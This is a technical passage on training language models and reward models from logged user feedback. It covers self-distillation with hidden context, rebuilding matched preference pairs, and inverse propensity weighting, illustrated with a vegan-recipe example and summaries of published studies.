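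SDPO also averages contexts differently from fine-tuning, because it measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to its informed version. If the informed version stayed fixed, the best model would be proportional to a geometric mean:

p(y | x) ∝ Π q(y | x, c)^P(c | x), multiplied over every context c

Suppose the informed version picks the suitable recipe 99 per cent of the time, whoever is asking. With 20 per cent vegans, fine-tuning leads to the vegan recipe 21 per cent of the time and the geometric mean to only 6. With the 88 per cent vegans found among the retries, the figures are 87 and 97. The geometric mean strengthens whichever need is most common in the data, which helps only if the data represent the people who will use the model. (In practice the informed version changes during training, so these figures are only a guide.)

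Training a separate model for each user removes the conflict between users. In one experiment, a simulated user consistently wanted short, casual answers suited to beginners. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model's answers beat the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95 per cent. When the researchers reversed another simulated user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model adapted again. The context was hidden in these experiments too, but it stayed the same from one example to the next except when the researchers changed it, so the model could learn it as a default.

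### When hidden context leaks into answers

Much of the 2026 research on this problem concerns mathematics. In a common method, on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model, the student, attempts a problem. A second copy, the teacher, also has the worked solution, and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The solution is privileged information, meaning it is available during training but not when the model is used, so it plays the same role as added context.

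Robert and Qader (2026) review this work in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and take from robotics the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the inputs it will have in use. In one driving experiment, a first system learned with access to the exact positions of everything around the car, and a second learned to imitate it using only a camera. This worked because the camera image showed much of the information the first system had been given. In contrast, a bare request for pasta contains no information about the user's diet.

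A student model that can't reconstruct the hidden information may behave as if it had it. Yang, Qin and colleagues (*Self-Distilled RLVR*, 2026) trained a model on problems that combine text and images. Afterwards, the model sometimes cited a "reference solution" that nobody had given it, and in one case it doubted its own calculation because the result didn't match the imaginary solution. These references became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

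Yang and colleagues start their explanation from the same averaging result. Suppose the pasta model has reached the best possible balance and offers the vegan recipe 20 per cent of the time. A training example from a vegan raises the score for that choice in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and one from anyone else lowers it in proportion to 0.2. Over all users these changes cancel, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2. But training proceeds in small batches, so the model's parameters keep changing after it reaches this balance. They argue that these changes accumulate and link features of the prompt to information that the prompt doesn't contain.

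Most prompts in logs appear only once and with a single context, so a model can more easily reduce its training loss by memorising, for example, that one particular wording came from a vegan. This may bring the loss on training prompts below the theoretical minimum for new prompts, but it doesn't help new users.

Results differ on how much harm this does. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the self-distilled model averaged 52.5 per cent on five benchmarks, a point above the untrained model. *CEPO* (2026) reports that self-distilled models scored below the untrained one on four of five benchmarks.

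In a product, a leak might be an assistant saying "I've left out the cheese, as you asked" to someone who never mentioned cheese. *GATES* (2026), which trained a model with access to a document, dropped questions that referred to the document and teacher answers that mentioned it. A developer can similarly remove the most obvious causes of leaks from logs by dropping revised responses that mention an earlier draft or a remark by the user. This filter wouldn't catch the chickpea recipe, which uses the hidden diet without mentioning it.

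Privileged information can also make a model express doubt less often. Robert and Qader describe several studies in which a teacher model that was given the answer assigned low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student model then stopped using these words and did less of the checking that they introduce. In one study, accuracy fell by up to 17 per cent in relative terms. An assistant trained on informed answers could stop asking clarifying questions for the same reason, though these mathematics experiments didn't test that.

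### When hidden context helps

Hossain and colleagues measured where a teacher's extra information makes a difference. They cut off a small model's attempts partway through and let the model continue, with or without the worked solution. On attempts that had originally failed, it reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time with the solution and 37 per cent without. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 per cent. The teacher's extra information therefore helps most on problems where the student is least able to follow the teacher.

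They then trained only on attempts that had reached the right answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this improved the average score on three competition benchmarks by 3.19 points, compared with 0.14 for the usual method. Most of these results come from single training runs, but they suggest a test for logged data. If the model sometimes fixes what the user complained about when it answers the original prompt again without seeing the complaint, it is capable of the improvement. In the earlier experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the larger model fixed 70 per cent of the problems without the feedback, which suggests that many complaints would pass this test.

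Passing is weaker evidence when the answer depends on a personal need, because a model that offers a vegan recipe in one attempt out of five will sometimes satisfy a vegan by luck. The developer still has to ask whether other people would want the same answer.

The form of the context matters as well. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher either a reference solution or a critique that kept the student's correct steps and changed only the faulty ones. Accuracy reached 35.8 per cent with the critique and 30.6 per cent with the reference solution. The reference solution lowered the probability of many tokens even in correct attempts, because its wording and approach differed from the student's. The test had only 30 problems, and the figures come from each method's best checkpoint, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The result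 still suggests that a user's remark about one fault may be a better training signal than a complete rewrite in the user's style.

A remark can also contain too little to learn from. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a task with answers in base 9, a number system without the digit 9. When the teacher had full reference solutions, the share of the student's calculations in base 9 ranged from 7 to 100 per cent, depending on how closely the teacher was updated to follow the student. The share stayed below 4 per cent when the teacher had only the final answer, because even the teacher didn't then calculate in base 9 and the student had no such calculations to imitate.

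Some methods try to detect harmful context automatically. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the teacher's influence on tokens where it disagrees strongly with the student, assuming that the privileged information caused the disagreement. This method did better than ordinary self-distillation on questions from four scientific fields. However, disagreement shows only that the context matters, not whether it applies to other users. On user logs, the same rule would weaken the push away from pecorino, but also the push away from a serious bug, because a user's bug report causes strong disagreement too.

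An improvement after training doesn't prove that the model learned from the context either. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained a model with the correct solution to each problem and then with the solution to a different problem. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 59.5 per cent with the correct solutions and to 67.6 per cent with the mismatched ones. Much of the gain may have come from abilities the model already had but wasn't using.

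This matters for SDPO because the main tests by Kleine Buening and colleagues compare the trained model with the untrained one and with ordinary fine-tuning. Neither comparison shows whether the users' actual messages were necessary. Training another model with each follow-up swapped for one from a different conversation would help show whether they were.

### Which context a model can learn

The theory and the experiments suggest that a shared model can learn context that the prompt implies or that applies to nearly everyone who sends it.

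| Added context | Example | What a shared model learns without it in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that anyone could check | Code crashes on an empty list | The corrected answer |
| A fact that is the same for everyone but new to the model | A library has renamed a command | The new fact, which may later go out of date |
| A need that the prompt implies | A summary style that depends on the type of article | The suitable answer |
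| A taste that most users share | Shorter answers | A better default, which some users will dislike |
| One user's lasting taste | Informal work emails | One user's taste as a default for everyone |
| A fact about one occasion | A vegan guest or a Monday meeting | A guess or an invented detail |

For the last two rows, the context has to be in the prompt when the model answers, whether it comes from a persona, a clarifying question or the user's own request. The revised response is still useful for training if the developer stores the context with it, because the model can then learn to suggest vegan recipes to vegans without learning to assume that every user is vegan.

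A developer who isn't sure which row applies can estimate the mutual information by fine-tuning two copies of the model on the same revised responses, one with the added context in its prompt and one without. The developer then compares the log-probabilities that the copies give to revised responses from new users. In the recipe case, perfectly trained copies would differ by ln(1 / 0.2) ≈ 1.61 on a vegan recipe and ln(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.22 on one with cheese, for a weighted average of 0.50, the same figure as before. For a renamed command, the gap should be close to zero because both copies can learn the new name.

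The new users should resemble the people the model will serve, because a test set drawn only from vegans who retried would show almost no gap. The estimate also measures how predictable the context is, not how much it matters. If one person in 100 has a nut allergy and receives a different recipe because of it, the mutual information is only about 0.06, but a wrong guess could put that person in hospital.

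## Rebuilding pairs so that both answers had the same information

Storing the added context with a mined pair lets a reward model learn that vegans prefer vegan recipes. The model can't learn from that pair what makes one vegan recipe better than another, because the log contains only one vegan recipe. To teach that, the developer needs a matched pair, in which both responses were produced with the same information and judged against the same need. Usually the developer has to generate at least one of them.

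The table applies four possible repairs to the pasta case. Only the middle two produce matched pairs.

| Repair | Prompt | Responses compared | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the context to the prompt | Pasta, vegan | Logged chickpea recipe and logged pecorino recipe | The user |
| Generate a rival to the revised response | Pasta, vegan | Logged chickpea recipe and a new vegan recipe | A new judge |
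| Generate a rival to the original response | Pasta | Logged pecorino recipe and a new recipe from the bare request | A new judge |
| Keep only feedback that every asker would want | Pasta | None, because this pair fails the test | The user, for pairs that pass |

### Adding the context to the prompt

The repair that takes the least compute keeps both recipes and adds "The dish must be vegan" to the prompt. Extracting that context takes about one model call per pair. The user's preference still applies because neither recipe has changed. The reward model can now correctly learn that, for a vegan, a vegan recipe is worth 3 points more than one with cheese.

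It learns little about writing quality, though, because the pecorino recipe's author never knew about the diet. A comparison is most informative about quality when both sides are equally likely to win. Statisticians measure this by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one side wins. In the earlier example of 1,000 retries, p(1 − p) is about 0.20 for plain retries, which depend on writing alone. For informed retries it averages 0.06, because the revised response wins 98 or 88 per cent of the time. The reward model must also use these pairs to estimate the value of meeting the need, which leaves about 0.03 for writing quality. The developer would need six or seven informed pairs to learn as much about writing as from one matched pair.

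Most mined datasets are worse than this because they omit the cases in which the revised response lost. A reward model can fit such data almost perfectly by increasing the weight it puts on meeting the stated need, whatever weight it puts on writing quality.

The reward model may also ignore the added context. If a vegan recipe wins every time the prompt mentions a vegan diet, "vegan recipes are better" fits the data as well as "vegan recipes are better for vegans". Pitis and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier dataset, where adding context mostly left the verdicts unchanged. In their own dataset, a different context reverses each preference. A 7-billion-parameter reward model they trained on it used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. For the pasta pair, the developer would add an example with the same two recipes in which the user wants cheese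 and the pecorino recipe wins.

### Generating a rival to the revised response

To compare two vegan recipes, the developer gives the model the request and the dietary requirement and asks for another recipe. Both recipes now meet the requirement, so the preference between them has to depend on something else, such as clearer timings or a complete list of steps, and the reward model learns which of these qualities make a vegan recipe better.

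The developer should generate the rival recipe from everything the model had when it wrote the chickpea recipe. If the pecorino recipe was still in the conversation, it should stay there, because otherwise only the logged recipe would have the advantage of being a second draft. The same model should also write both recipes. A rival from a newer model may win because of its style, and the reward model could then learn to recognise the newer model instead of better recipes. A developer who can't run the old model can generate both vegan recipes with the current one. The log then supplies only the request and the need, which still come from a real user.

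The user's original preference can't label the rebuilt pair. The user preferred the chickpea recipe to the pecorino one, but never read the new vegan recipe and might have liked it more than the chickpea one. The pair therefore needs a new judge, who must know about the diet, since judges without that context often miss the improvement it made possible.

A new judge also makes new mistakes. Suppose the judge reverses the verdict the user would have given in one pair out of five, at random. The better-written recipe then wins

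0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 ≈ 0.639

of the matched pairs, and the reward model gives writing quality a weight of ln(0.639 / 0.361) ≈ 0.57. The true weight is 1, but the unrepaired mixture of plain and informed retries gave 0.31. Random mistakes therefore do less damage here than the original confounding. Systematic mistakes are more serious: if the judge favours long recipes, the reward model will too, and more pairs won't help. Human judges are no guarantee of accuracy. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as 65 per cent between annotators, although missing context probably causes some of the disagreement.

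Each pair needs one new response and two judgements, one for each order of the answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues spent about $2,000 on model calls for experiments with roughly 3,000 cases, most of which needed several revisions and judgements. At that rate, rebuilding a pair and judging it automatically would cost less than a dollar.

### Generating a rival to the original response

The developer can also generate another answer to the bare pasta request and compare it with the pecorino recipe. The model didn't know about the diet when it wrote either one. If the old recipe omits a step and the new one is complete, the new one should be preferred, and the reward model learns what makes a good answer to the original prompt. This takes the same resources as generating a second answer to compare with the revised response.

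Here the judge's instructions should include what the user said and how many other people are likely to share the need. If told only to satisfy a vegan, the judge would choose any new recipe that happened to be vegan, which would bring back the error of preferring vegan recipes for everyone. If 20 per cent of people are vegan, a cheese recipe should still beat an equally well-written vegan one. When the user has reported a crash, everyone needs code that doesn't crash, so the judge should check whether the new code still does.

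If a developer skips the judge and assumes that any new answer beats the one the user disliked, some pairs will get the wrong label. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, 75 per cent of the responses that led to a retry were poor, compared with 50 per cent of fresh ones. The fresh response is better in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5 per cent of pairs and worse in 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent. The other half are ties, so a quarter of the remaining pairs would be mislabelled. The error rate would be higher for users who objected only to an unmet need, because their original responses may have been as good as any other answer to the bare prompt.

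### Keeping feedback that every asker would want

The last repair filters the existing pairs without generating new text. The developer keeps the original prompt, both logged responses and the user's verdict only where the added context would matter to anyone who sent that prompt. This removes the pasta pair but keeps the one with the corrected sorting function. The reward model then learns better default answers from the remaining pairs.

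This requires one model call per remark and discards a large share of the data, since the filter built by Don-Yehiya and colleagues rejected just over half of the remarks. Some personal details will also get through. A user might mention in the crash report that the list contains invoice numbers, and the revised code might then be written for invoices. Don-Yehiya and colleagues told the models revising answers to use only information available when the user first asked and not to mention the revision. A developer could rewrite the sorting function under a similar rule, with the bug report as the only exception. The user's verdict would then cover only the repair, so a judge should check the rest of the new text.

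A reward model trained only on these pairs would never learn how to answer a user who says they are vegan. The developer can fix the rejected pairs with one of the other repairs instead of discarding them.

### What published pipelines compare

The table compares *WildFeedback*, described earlier, with two other pipelines. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the real response that a user disliked as the rejected answer and a new response from the model in training as the preferred one. Peng and colleagues score single responses for their reward model, WildReward.

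| Pipeline | Information behind the preferred response | Information behind the rejected response | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 version | Conversation and summary of the user's wishes | Conversation | The complaint |
| *WildFeedback*, version written by the model in training | Conversation and summary | Conversation | The complaint, plus a check by GPT-4 |
| Wang and colleagues, algorithm as published | Conversation | Conversation | The complaint |
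| Wang and colleagues, experiment on user conversations | Conversation, complaint and an instruction to improve | Conversation | The complaint |
| Peng and colleagues | No pairs: each response has the conversation before it | No pairs | The user's next message |

In *WildFeedback*, the model that writes the preferred response is given a summary of the user's wishes and is also told to be safe, so the two responses in a pair differ in both instructions. When the model in training writes both responses, GPT-4 compares them using the summary as a checklist, and the researchers discard pairs that don't fit the user's wishes. This filter left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs, depending on the model, compared with 20,281 in the GPT-4 version. It removes preferred responses that failed to use the summary, but it may also keep more of the pairs in which the summary made the most difference.

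*WildFeedback* compared its data with UltraFeedback, whose prompts come from instruction datasets. For this comparison, the same model answered each UltraFeedback prompt several times with the same information, and GPT-4 chose the better response. *WildFeedback* trained three models on two versions of each dataset. On AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, the models trained on its data scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher in five of the six comparisons and 1.2 points lower in the sixth. Training raised scores by an average of 9.7 points with the *WildFeedback* data and 8.0 with UltraFeedback. The prompts differed too, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra information, but pairs with equal information achieved most of the gain. A developer could convert the *WildFeedback* data into matched pairs by giving the model the stored summary for both responses and judging them against the checklist.

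Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test using 88,920 conversations, of which 10,632 contained dissatisfaction. A dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revision in only 491, so confirmed mined pairs were rare. They first trained on those 491, then compared three ways of building more pairs. The table shows WildBench scores after two rounds.

| Training data | Preferred response | Rejected response | 7B model | 14B model |
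|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.66 | 55.08 |
| The 491 pairs only | Logged revision | Logged original | 49.11 | 54.93 |
| DRIFT | New, written with the complaint | Logged response that a user disliked | 51.69 | 58.30 |
| IterDPO | New, written with the complaint | New, written without the complaint | 46.17 | 51.38 |
| SPIN | Logged response that a user liked | New, from the same conversation | 37.86 | 44.04 |

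IterDPO comes closest to isolating added information, because the same model wrote both responses and saw the complaint for only one. Training on roughly 11,000 of these examples lowered the scores, but training on about 4,000 raised them slightly above those of the untrained models, to 48.94 and 56.63. DRIFT builds its preferred responses in the same way, so its advantage must come mainly from the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the real failures in those responses. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT wrote them, so the two responses in each pair also came from different models.

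Extra information doesn't seem necessary for the gain. On UltraFeedback prompts, Wang and colleagues generated the preferred response from the same prompt as the rejected one, without a user complaint. The best scores rose by 2.25 and 4.19 points, compared with 3.03 and 3.29 on the user conversations. But DRIFT has no judge to check that a new response is better than the old one, and the researchers' proof that training helps assumes that it is better often enough.

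The SPIN result shows the risk of giving both responses the same information without judging again which is better. Both responses in each pair answered the same conversation, but SPIN counted the logged response as the winner because a user had liked it, and that user never saw the new one. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a fixed set of preferred responses that became outdated. Wrong labels could also have contributed, if the new model often wrote better answers than the older ChatGPT.

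Peng and colleagues avoid comparing unlike responses. A language model reads the user's next message and gives the response before it a score s, from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. The reward model learns the probability that a response exceeds each level, and its final score is

R = 1 + P(s > 1) + P(s > 2) + P(s > 3)

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. In the pasta case, the chickpea recipe would get a high score after a conversation that mentions the diet, so the reward model has the context. But the pecorino recipe would still get a low score because of the diet, even though the request before it didn't mention one.

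The finished reward model, WildReward, can judge new matched pairs. Peng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of about 20,000 prompts eight times during training, and used DPO to train it to prefer the answer WildReward scored highest to the one it scored lowest. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 per cent, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, did the scoring. Choosing from four answers generated before training began gave only 58.6. WildReward's judgments are also more reliable when its scores for the two answers are further apart. On one benchmark, its accuracy was 87 per cent for the half of the pairs with a gap above 0.2. A developer could accept WildReward's choice for such pairs and send those with smaller gaps to human judges.

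### Splitting a manual edit

A developer can often use a user's edit to build a fairer comparison than the logged pair. This is useful because the user can't edit the same email again as if for the first time, whereas a model can write another vegan recipe.

Suppose a user asks for an email to the team about a training session. The assistant writes, "I hope this email finds you well. I am writing to let you know that a training session will take place soon." The user changes this to "Hi all, we'll do the training in Monday's team meeting." The edit adds the fact that the training will take place in Monday's team meeting, and it also makes the wording shorter and less formal.

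1. List every change between the two texts, with one item for each fact or change of wording.
2. Mark an item as a new fact if a careful writer couldn't have known it from the saved record. Mark corrections of checkable errors separately.
3. Apply only the new facts and corrections to the original response. Here that gives, "I hope this email finds you well. I am writing to let you know that the training session will take place in Monday's team meeting."
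4. Add the new facts to the prompt in neutral words, such as "The session will take place in Monday's team meeting." Leave the user's phrasing out.
5. Pair this facts-only version with the user's full edit. Both now contain the same facts, so the pair mainly compares wording.
6. Have another model list the facts in each text without seeing the earlier list. If the lists differ, correct the split or discard the pair.
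7. Generate a new draft from the expanded prompt. If it lacks a fact that the edit contains, that fact is probably missing from the prompt.

This pair can keep the user's original preference as its label. The user could have added the meeting and stopped, but went on to change the style, which suggests a preference for the final wording. The pair also makes the theory of Misra and colleagues more plausible, because their assumption about the rates of opposite edits is conditional on the recorded context, which now includes the meeting.

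The verdict is weaker than a direct comparison, because the user never saw the facts-only version. Editing a draft also changes what people write, and a poor draft can limit the final text, according to *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). A reward model might also learn to recognise human writing instead of learning what the user improved. To avoid that, the developer can generate two drafts from the expanded prompt and have a judge compare them, using the edit only as a source of facts and preferences.

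The changes of wording may reflect a lasting taste or a single occasion. PROSE, a method developed by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, can help check which. A model describes the user's preferences, writes a new text from the description, compares it with the user's own text and revises the description. It then splits the description into single preferences, scores each against the user's other relevant texts, from −2 for a clear contradiction to +2 for clear support, and drops those with a low average. In tests with GPT-4o acting as the user, PROSE improved the generated texts by 33 per cent over an earlier method that learns from edits. For the training email, the developer would check whether the user's other messages support "prefers short, informal emails" before storing it as a lasting preference.

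Edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another, is a poor check on the split. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that edit distance varied widely even between texts generated from identical preferences. On their benchmark, it barely correlated with how accurately a method inferred the user's preferences. Asking a model whether the text showed each preference gave a correlation of 0.73. The same item-by-item approach suits checking the facts and wording in a manual edit.

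### Choosing a repair

The table gives a default for each type of event, assuming that the user accepted the revised response. If the user added context, the developer can also keep the logged pair with that context in the prompt, to teach the reward model to use it. These extra pairs should include cases where the opposite context reverses the preference.

| Event | Responses to compare | Prompt to store | Who decides |
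|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry, or the same request in clearer words | The two logged responses | Original prompt | The user |
| New requirement or facts about the user | The revised response and a rival written with the same context | Original prompt and added context | A judge who knows the context |
| Complaint without a correction | The original response and a new answer to the same prompt | Original prompt | A judge who knows the complaint and checks whether it was justified |
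| Correction that every asker would want | The two logged responses | Original prompt | The user, after a filter for personal details |
| Style request | Two responses written with the request | Original prompt and style request | A judge who knows the request |
| Manual edit, wording only | The original response and the edit | Original prompt, plus the user's taste if few others share it | The user |
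| Manual edit with new facts | The facts-only version and the full edit | Original prompt and new facts | The user, after a check that both texts contain the same facts |

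## Reweighting logged pairs by the chance that they were recorded

Weighting takes less work than rebuilding pairs because the developer leaves every text as it is and changes only how much each pair counts in training. For the same reason, weighting can't remove information from a text. A recipe that the model wrote with a vegan diet in its context still reflects that diet, whether its pair counts once or 20 times.

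In the earlier example of 1,000 people who got a cheese recipe, the 50 vegans produced 30 retries and the other 950 people produced 19. A developer could restore each group's true share by counting each vegan's retry 50/30 ≈ 1.67 times and each of the others 950/19 = 50 times. Vegans would then make up 5 per cent of the weighted data, the same as their share of users. But every accepted pair from a vegan would still favour a vegan recipe over a cheese one. If the other 19 people wanted less garlic or a quicker dish, no pair would contain a rejected vegan recipe, and the reward model would still learn to score vegan recipes higher.

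Reweighting helps when the log contains fair comparisons in the wrong proportions. These comparisons can be plain retries or matched pairs that a developer has rebuilt. If the log contains neither, reweighting doesn't help.

### Weighting plain retries

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 retries follow vague prompts and 200 follow detailed ones. People who wrote a vague prompt usually have something to add, so only 5 per cent of their retries are plain. After detailed prompts, 55 per cent of retries are plain.

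| Prompt | Retries | Plain retries | Propensity | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 20 | 800 |
| Detailed | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 200 |

A developer who keeps only the 150 plain retries cuts the share of vague prompts from 80 to 27 per cent. Inverse propensity weighting restores the original share by giving each plain retry a weight of one over its propensity. Each plain retry after a vague prompt then counts as 20 retries, itself and the 19 that the developer left out because the user added something.

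The proportions matter if people judge answers to the two kinds of prompt differently. Suppose users prefer the shorter of two equally informed answers 70 per cent of the time after a vague prompt and 40 per cent of the time after a detailed one. Over all 1,000 retries, the shorter answer would win 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 per cent of such comparisons. In the 150 plain retries, it wins (40 × 0.7 + 110 × 0.4) / 150 = 48 per cent, which suggests a slight preference for longer answers. Applying the weights brings the figure back to 64 per cent.

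To see why this works in general, let A be 1 if a retry is plain and 0 otherwise, V be 1 if the user would prefer the shorter answer, z be the type of prompt, and e(z) be the propensity. Among retries with the same type of prompt,

E[A · V / e(z) | z] = P(A = 1 | z) · E[V | z] / e(z) = E[V | z]

Averaging over prompt types gives the result for all retries. The first step assumes that, among people with the same prompt type, those who make plain retries have the same tastes as those who explain what they want. If impatient people tend both to press "regenerate" and to like short answers, the 70 per cent is too high, and weighting by prompt type won't correct it. The propensity must also be above zero for every prompt type.

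To train a reward model, the developer puts the weights into the usual loss:

loss = Σ wᵢ · [−log σ(r(xᵢ, winner) − r(xᵢ, loser))] / Σ wᵢ

The same method works for matched pairs. If a quality filter keeps 60 per cent of rebuilt coding pairs and 20 per cent of rebuilt email pairs, weighting the remaining coding pairs by 1.67 and the remaining email pairs by 5 restores the original mix.

### Where the method comes from

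Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, use inverse propensity weighting to learn from logged bandit data. They want to know how well a new policy h would have done, using only the log of an old policy h₀. If δ(x, y) is the score for the user's reaction, the average score of the new policy is

E over y from h [δ(x, y)] = Σ h(y | x) · δ(x, y) = Σ h₀(y | x) · [h(y | x) / h₀(y | x)] · δ(x, y)

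The last sum is an average over responses from the old policy, which are the ones in the log. Each logged response therefore gets the weight h(y | x) / h₀(y | x). If the old assistant offered a cheese recipe 80 per cent of the time and a vegan one 20 per cent, and a new assistant would offer each half the time, the cheese recipe gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the vegan one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

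These weights become extreme for whole texts. If a new model gives each of 300 tokens a probability 2 per cent higher than the old model did, the response's weight is 1.02^300 ≈ 380. A developer with retry logs can avoid this by weighting for the type of event, because there are far fewer event types than possible answers.

Work on search engines is closer to the retry problem, because the propensity there describes what users do. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) is based on the fact that people can click only on results they notice. If people notice the tenth result 10 per cent of the time, a click on it gets a weight of 10. A relevant result in that position then contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, the same as one that everybody notices. The method needs propensities only for clicked results, just as the retry example needs them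 only for plain retries.

Joachims and colleagues tested this weighting with simulated clicks on a Yahoo dataset with known relevance labels. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted ranking system approached the quality of one trained on all the labels, while a system that ignored the bias hardly improved. But the unweighted system did better on small datasets, because large weights on a few clicks made the weighted one unstable. They also used 21 days of real clicks from a search engine for scientific articles, and report that weighting substantially improved its results.

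They then gave the system wrong propensities. Overestimating the small ones still worked better than ignoring the bias, but underestimating them could do harm. A developer who can't tell whether 3 or 5 per cent of retries after vague prompts are plain should therefore assume 5, which gives a weight of 20 instead of 33.

### Effective sample size

Weights correct the proportions but make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision:

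n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the 150 plain retries, this is 1,000² / (40 × 20² + 110 × 1.82²) ≈ 61. The formula follows from an approximation for the variance of a weighted average m, which Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, also use:

variance of m ≈ Σ wᵢ² (vᵢ − m)² / (Σ wᵢ)²

If the average squared deviation is s² at every weight, this becomes s² / n_eff. In the example, the weighted figure of 64 per cent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 4 for 150 pairs drawn at random from all retries.

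Nearly all of the loss in effective sample size comes from having only 40 retries after vague prompts, so the developer would gain most by collecting more of them. With the vague share held at 80 per cent, another 40 plain retries after vague prompts would raise the effective sample size from 61 to about 120. Another 110 after detailed prompts would raise it only to about 62.

### Clipping and self-normalisation

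Clipping sets an upper limit on the weights. It makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the original distortion.

| Largest weight allowed | Weighted share of vague prompts | Estimated preference for shorter answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no clipping) | 80% | 64% | 61 |
| 10 | 67% | 60% | 83 |
| 5 | 50% | 55% | 117 |
| 1 (no weighting) | 27% | 48% | 150 |

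The best limit depends on how much data the developer has. With 150 pairs, the full weights give a typical error of 5.9 percentage points from distortion and chance combined, and clipping the weights at 10 gives 6.6. With a quarter as many pairs, the errors are 11.9 and 11.2, so clipping helps slightly. Joachims and colleagues likewise found that clipping improved their weighted system when clicks were scarce.

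Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. Suppose the true propensity after vague prompts is 5 per cent, but by chance only 30 of the 800 retries are plain. Dividing by 1,000 would give

(30 × 20 × 0.7 + 110 × 1.82 × 0.4) / 1,000 ≈ 0.50

The weights now add up to only 800, and dividing by that total gives about 0.63, close to the true 0.64. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias, which disappears as the data grow. A developer who estimates the propensity by counting gets much the same protection, because 30 plain retries out of 800 give a weight of 26.7, which brings the total back to 800.

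Swaminathan and Joachims proposed self-normalisation for training to address a failure they call propensity overfitting. In a version of their example, an assistant picks one of 100 templates at random for each request, and users give 2 points for the right template and 1 for any other. A new policy that memorises and repeats every logged choice gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 on each record. Its estimated score is at least 100 points per request, although no policy can earn more than 2. After self-normalisation, the memorising policy scores about 1.01 and a policy that always picks the right template scores 2.

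This failure can occur only when the weights depend on the policy being trained. The weights for plain retries are fixed beforehand, so a reward model can't exploit them. Dividing these weights by their sum doesn't change which reward model fits best, but it does change the averages the developer reports and the size of each training step.

### Penalising uncertain estimates

Even after clipping, a new policy can look good because of a few heavily weighted records. Counterfactual risk minimisation therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In terms of scores to be maximised, the developer chooses the policy with the highest value of

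estimated score − λ · √(variance of the weighted scores / n)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one policy has an estimated score of 0.64 with a standard error of 0.02, and another has 0.66 with a standard error of 0.08. With λ at 1, the method prefers the first, by 0.62 to 0.58.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested the method on four datasets in which a system assigns several labels to each item. They hid the correct labels and gave the learner only the number of the old system's labels that were wrong. On a dataset with 22 possible labels, the old system made 3.4 errors per item, ordinary weighting reduced this to 2.8, and the penalty reduced it to 2.2. Training on the correct labels gave 1.2. The gain over ordinary weighting was statistically significant on all four datasets but very small on one, where errors fell from 0.921 to 0.918.

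### When a reward model doesn't need weights

Reweighting doesn't always change what a model learns. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, study search models that predict clicks from the sum of a position score and a relevance score. They prove that how often each result appeared in each position doesn't affect what such a model learns, provided that the model can represent users' behaviour exactly and the log contains enough variation to separate the two scores.

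The same reasoning applies to the plain retries. A reward model that can distinguish vague prompts from detailed ones can learn that the shorter answer wins 70 per cent of the time after vague prompts and 40 per cent after detailed ones. Counting each vague prompt 20 times doesn't change either figure. But a model with a single setting for answer length has to use one value for both kinds of prompt. Without weights, it would score shorter answers about 0.08 points below longer ones (ln(0.48/0.52) ≈ −0.08), and with weights about 0.58 points above them (ln(0.64/0.36) ≈ 0.58).

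Large reward models read the whole prompt and are probably closer to the flexible case, though none represents users exactly. Correcting a large imbalance may therefore not improve the model much, but it will certainly reduce precision. A developer can check whether the weights help by training the model with and without them and comparing the two on matched pairs that have the right mix of prompts. For reported averages, such as the share of users who prefer a new version, the weights are necessary whatever the test shows.

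### Who edits

Edits raise a similar problem, because some people edit far more than others. As explained earlier, Misra and colleagues can treat edits as ordinary preferences only by making an assumption about the rates of opposite edits. If q(B | A) is the chance that a user turns text A into text B in a given context, this balance assumption is

q(B | A) / q(A | B) = π*(B) / π*(A)

where π* is an ideal policy that keeps expected editing low without moving too far from the reference model. It has the form π*(y) ∝ πref(y) · e^(−c(y)/β), where c(y) is the amount of editing that text y is expected to need.

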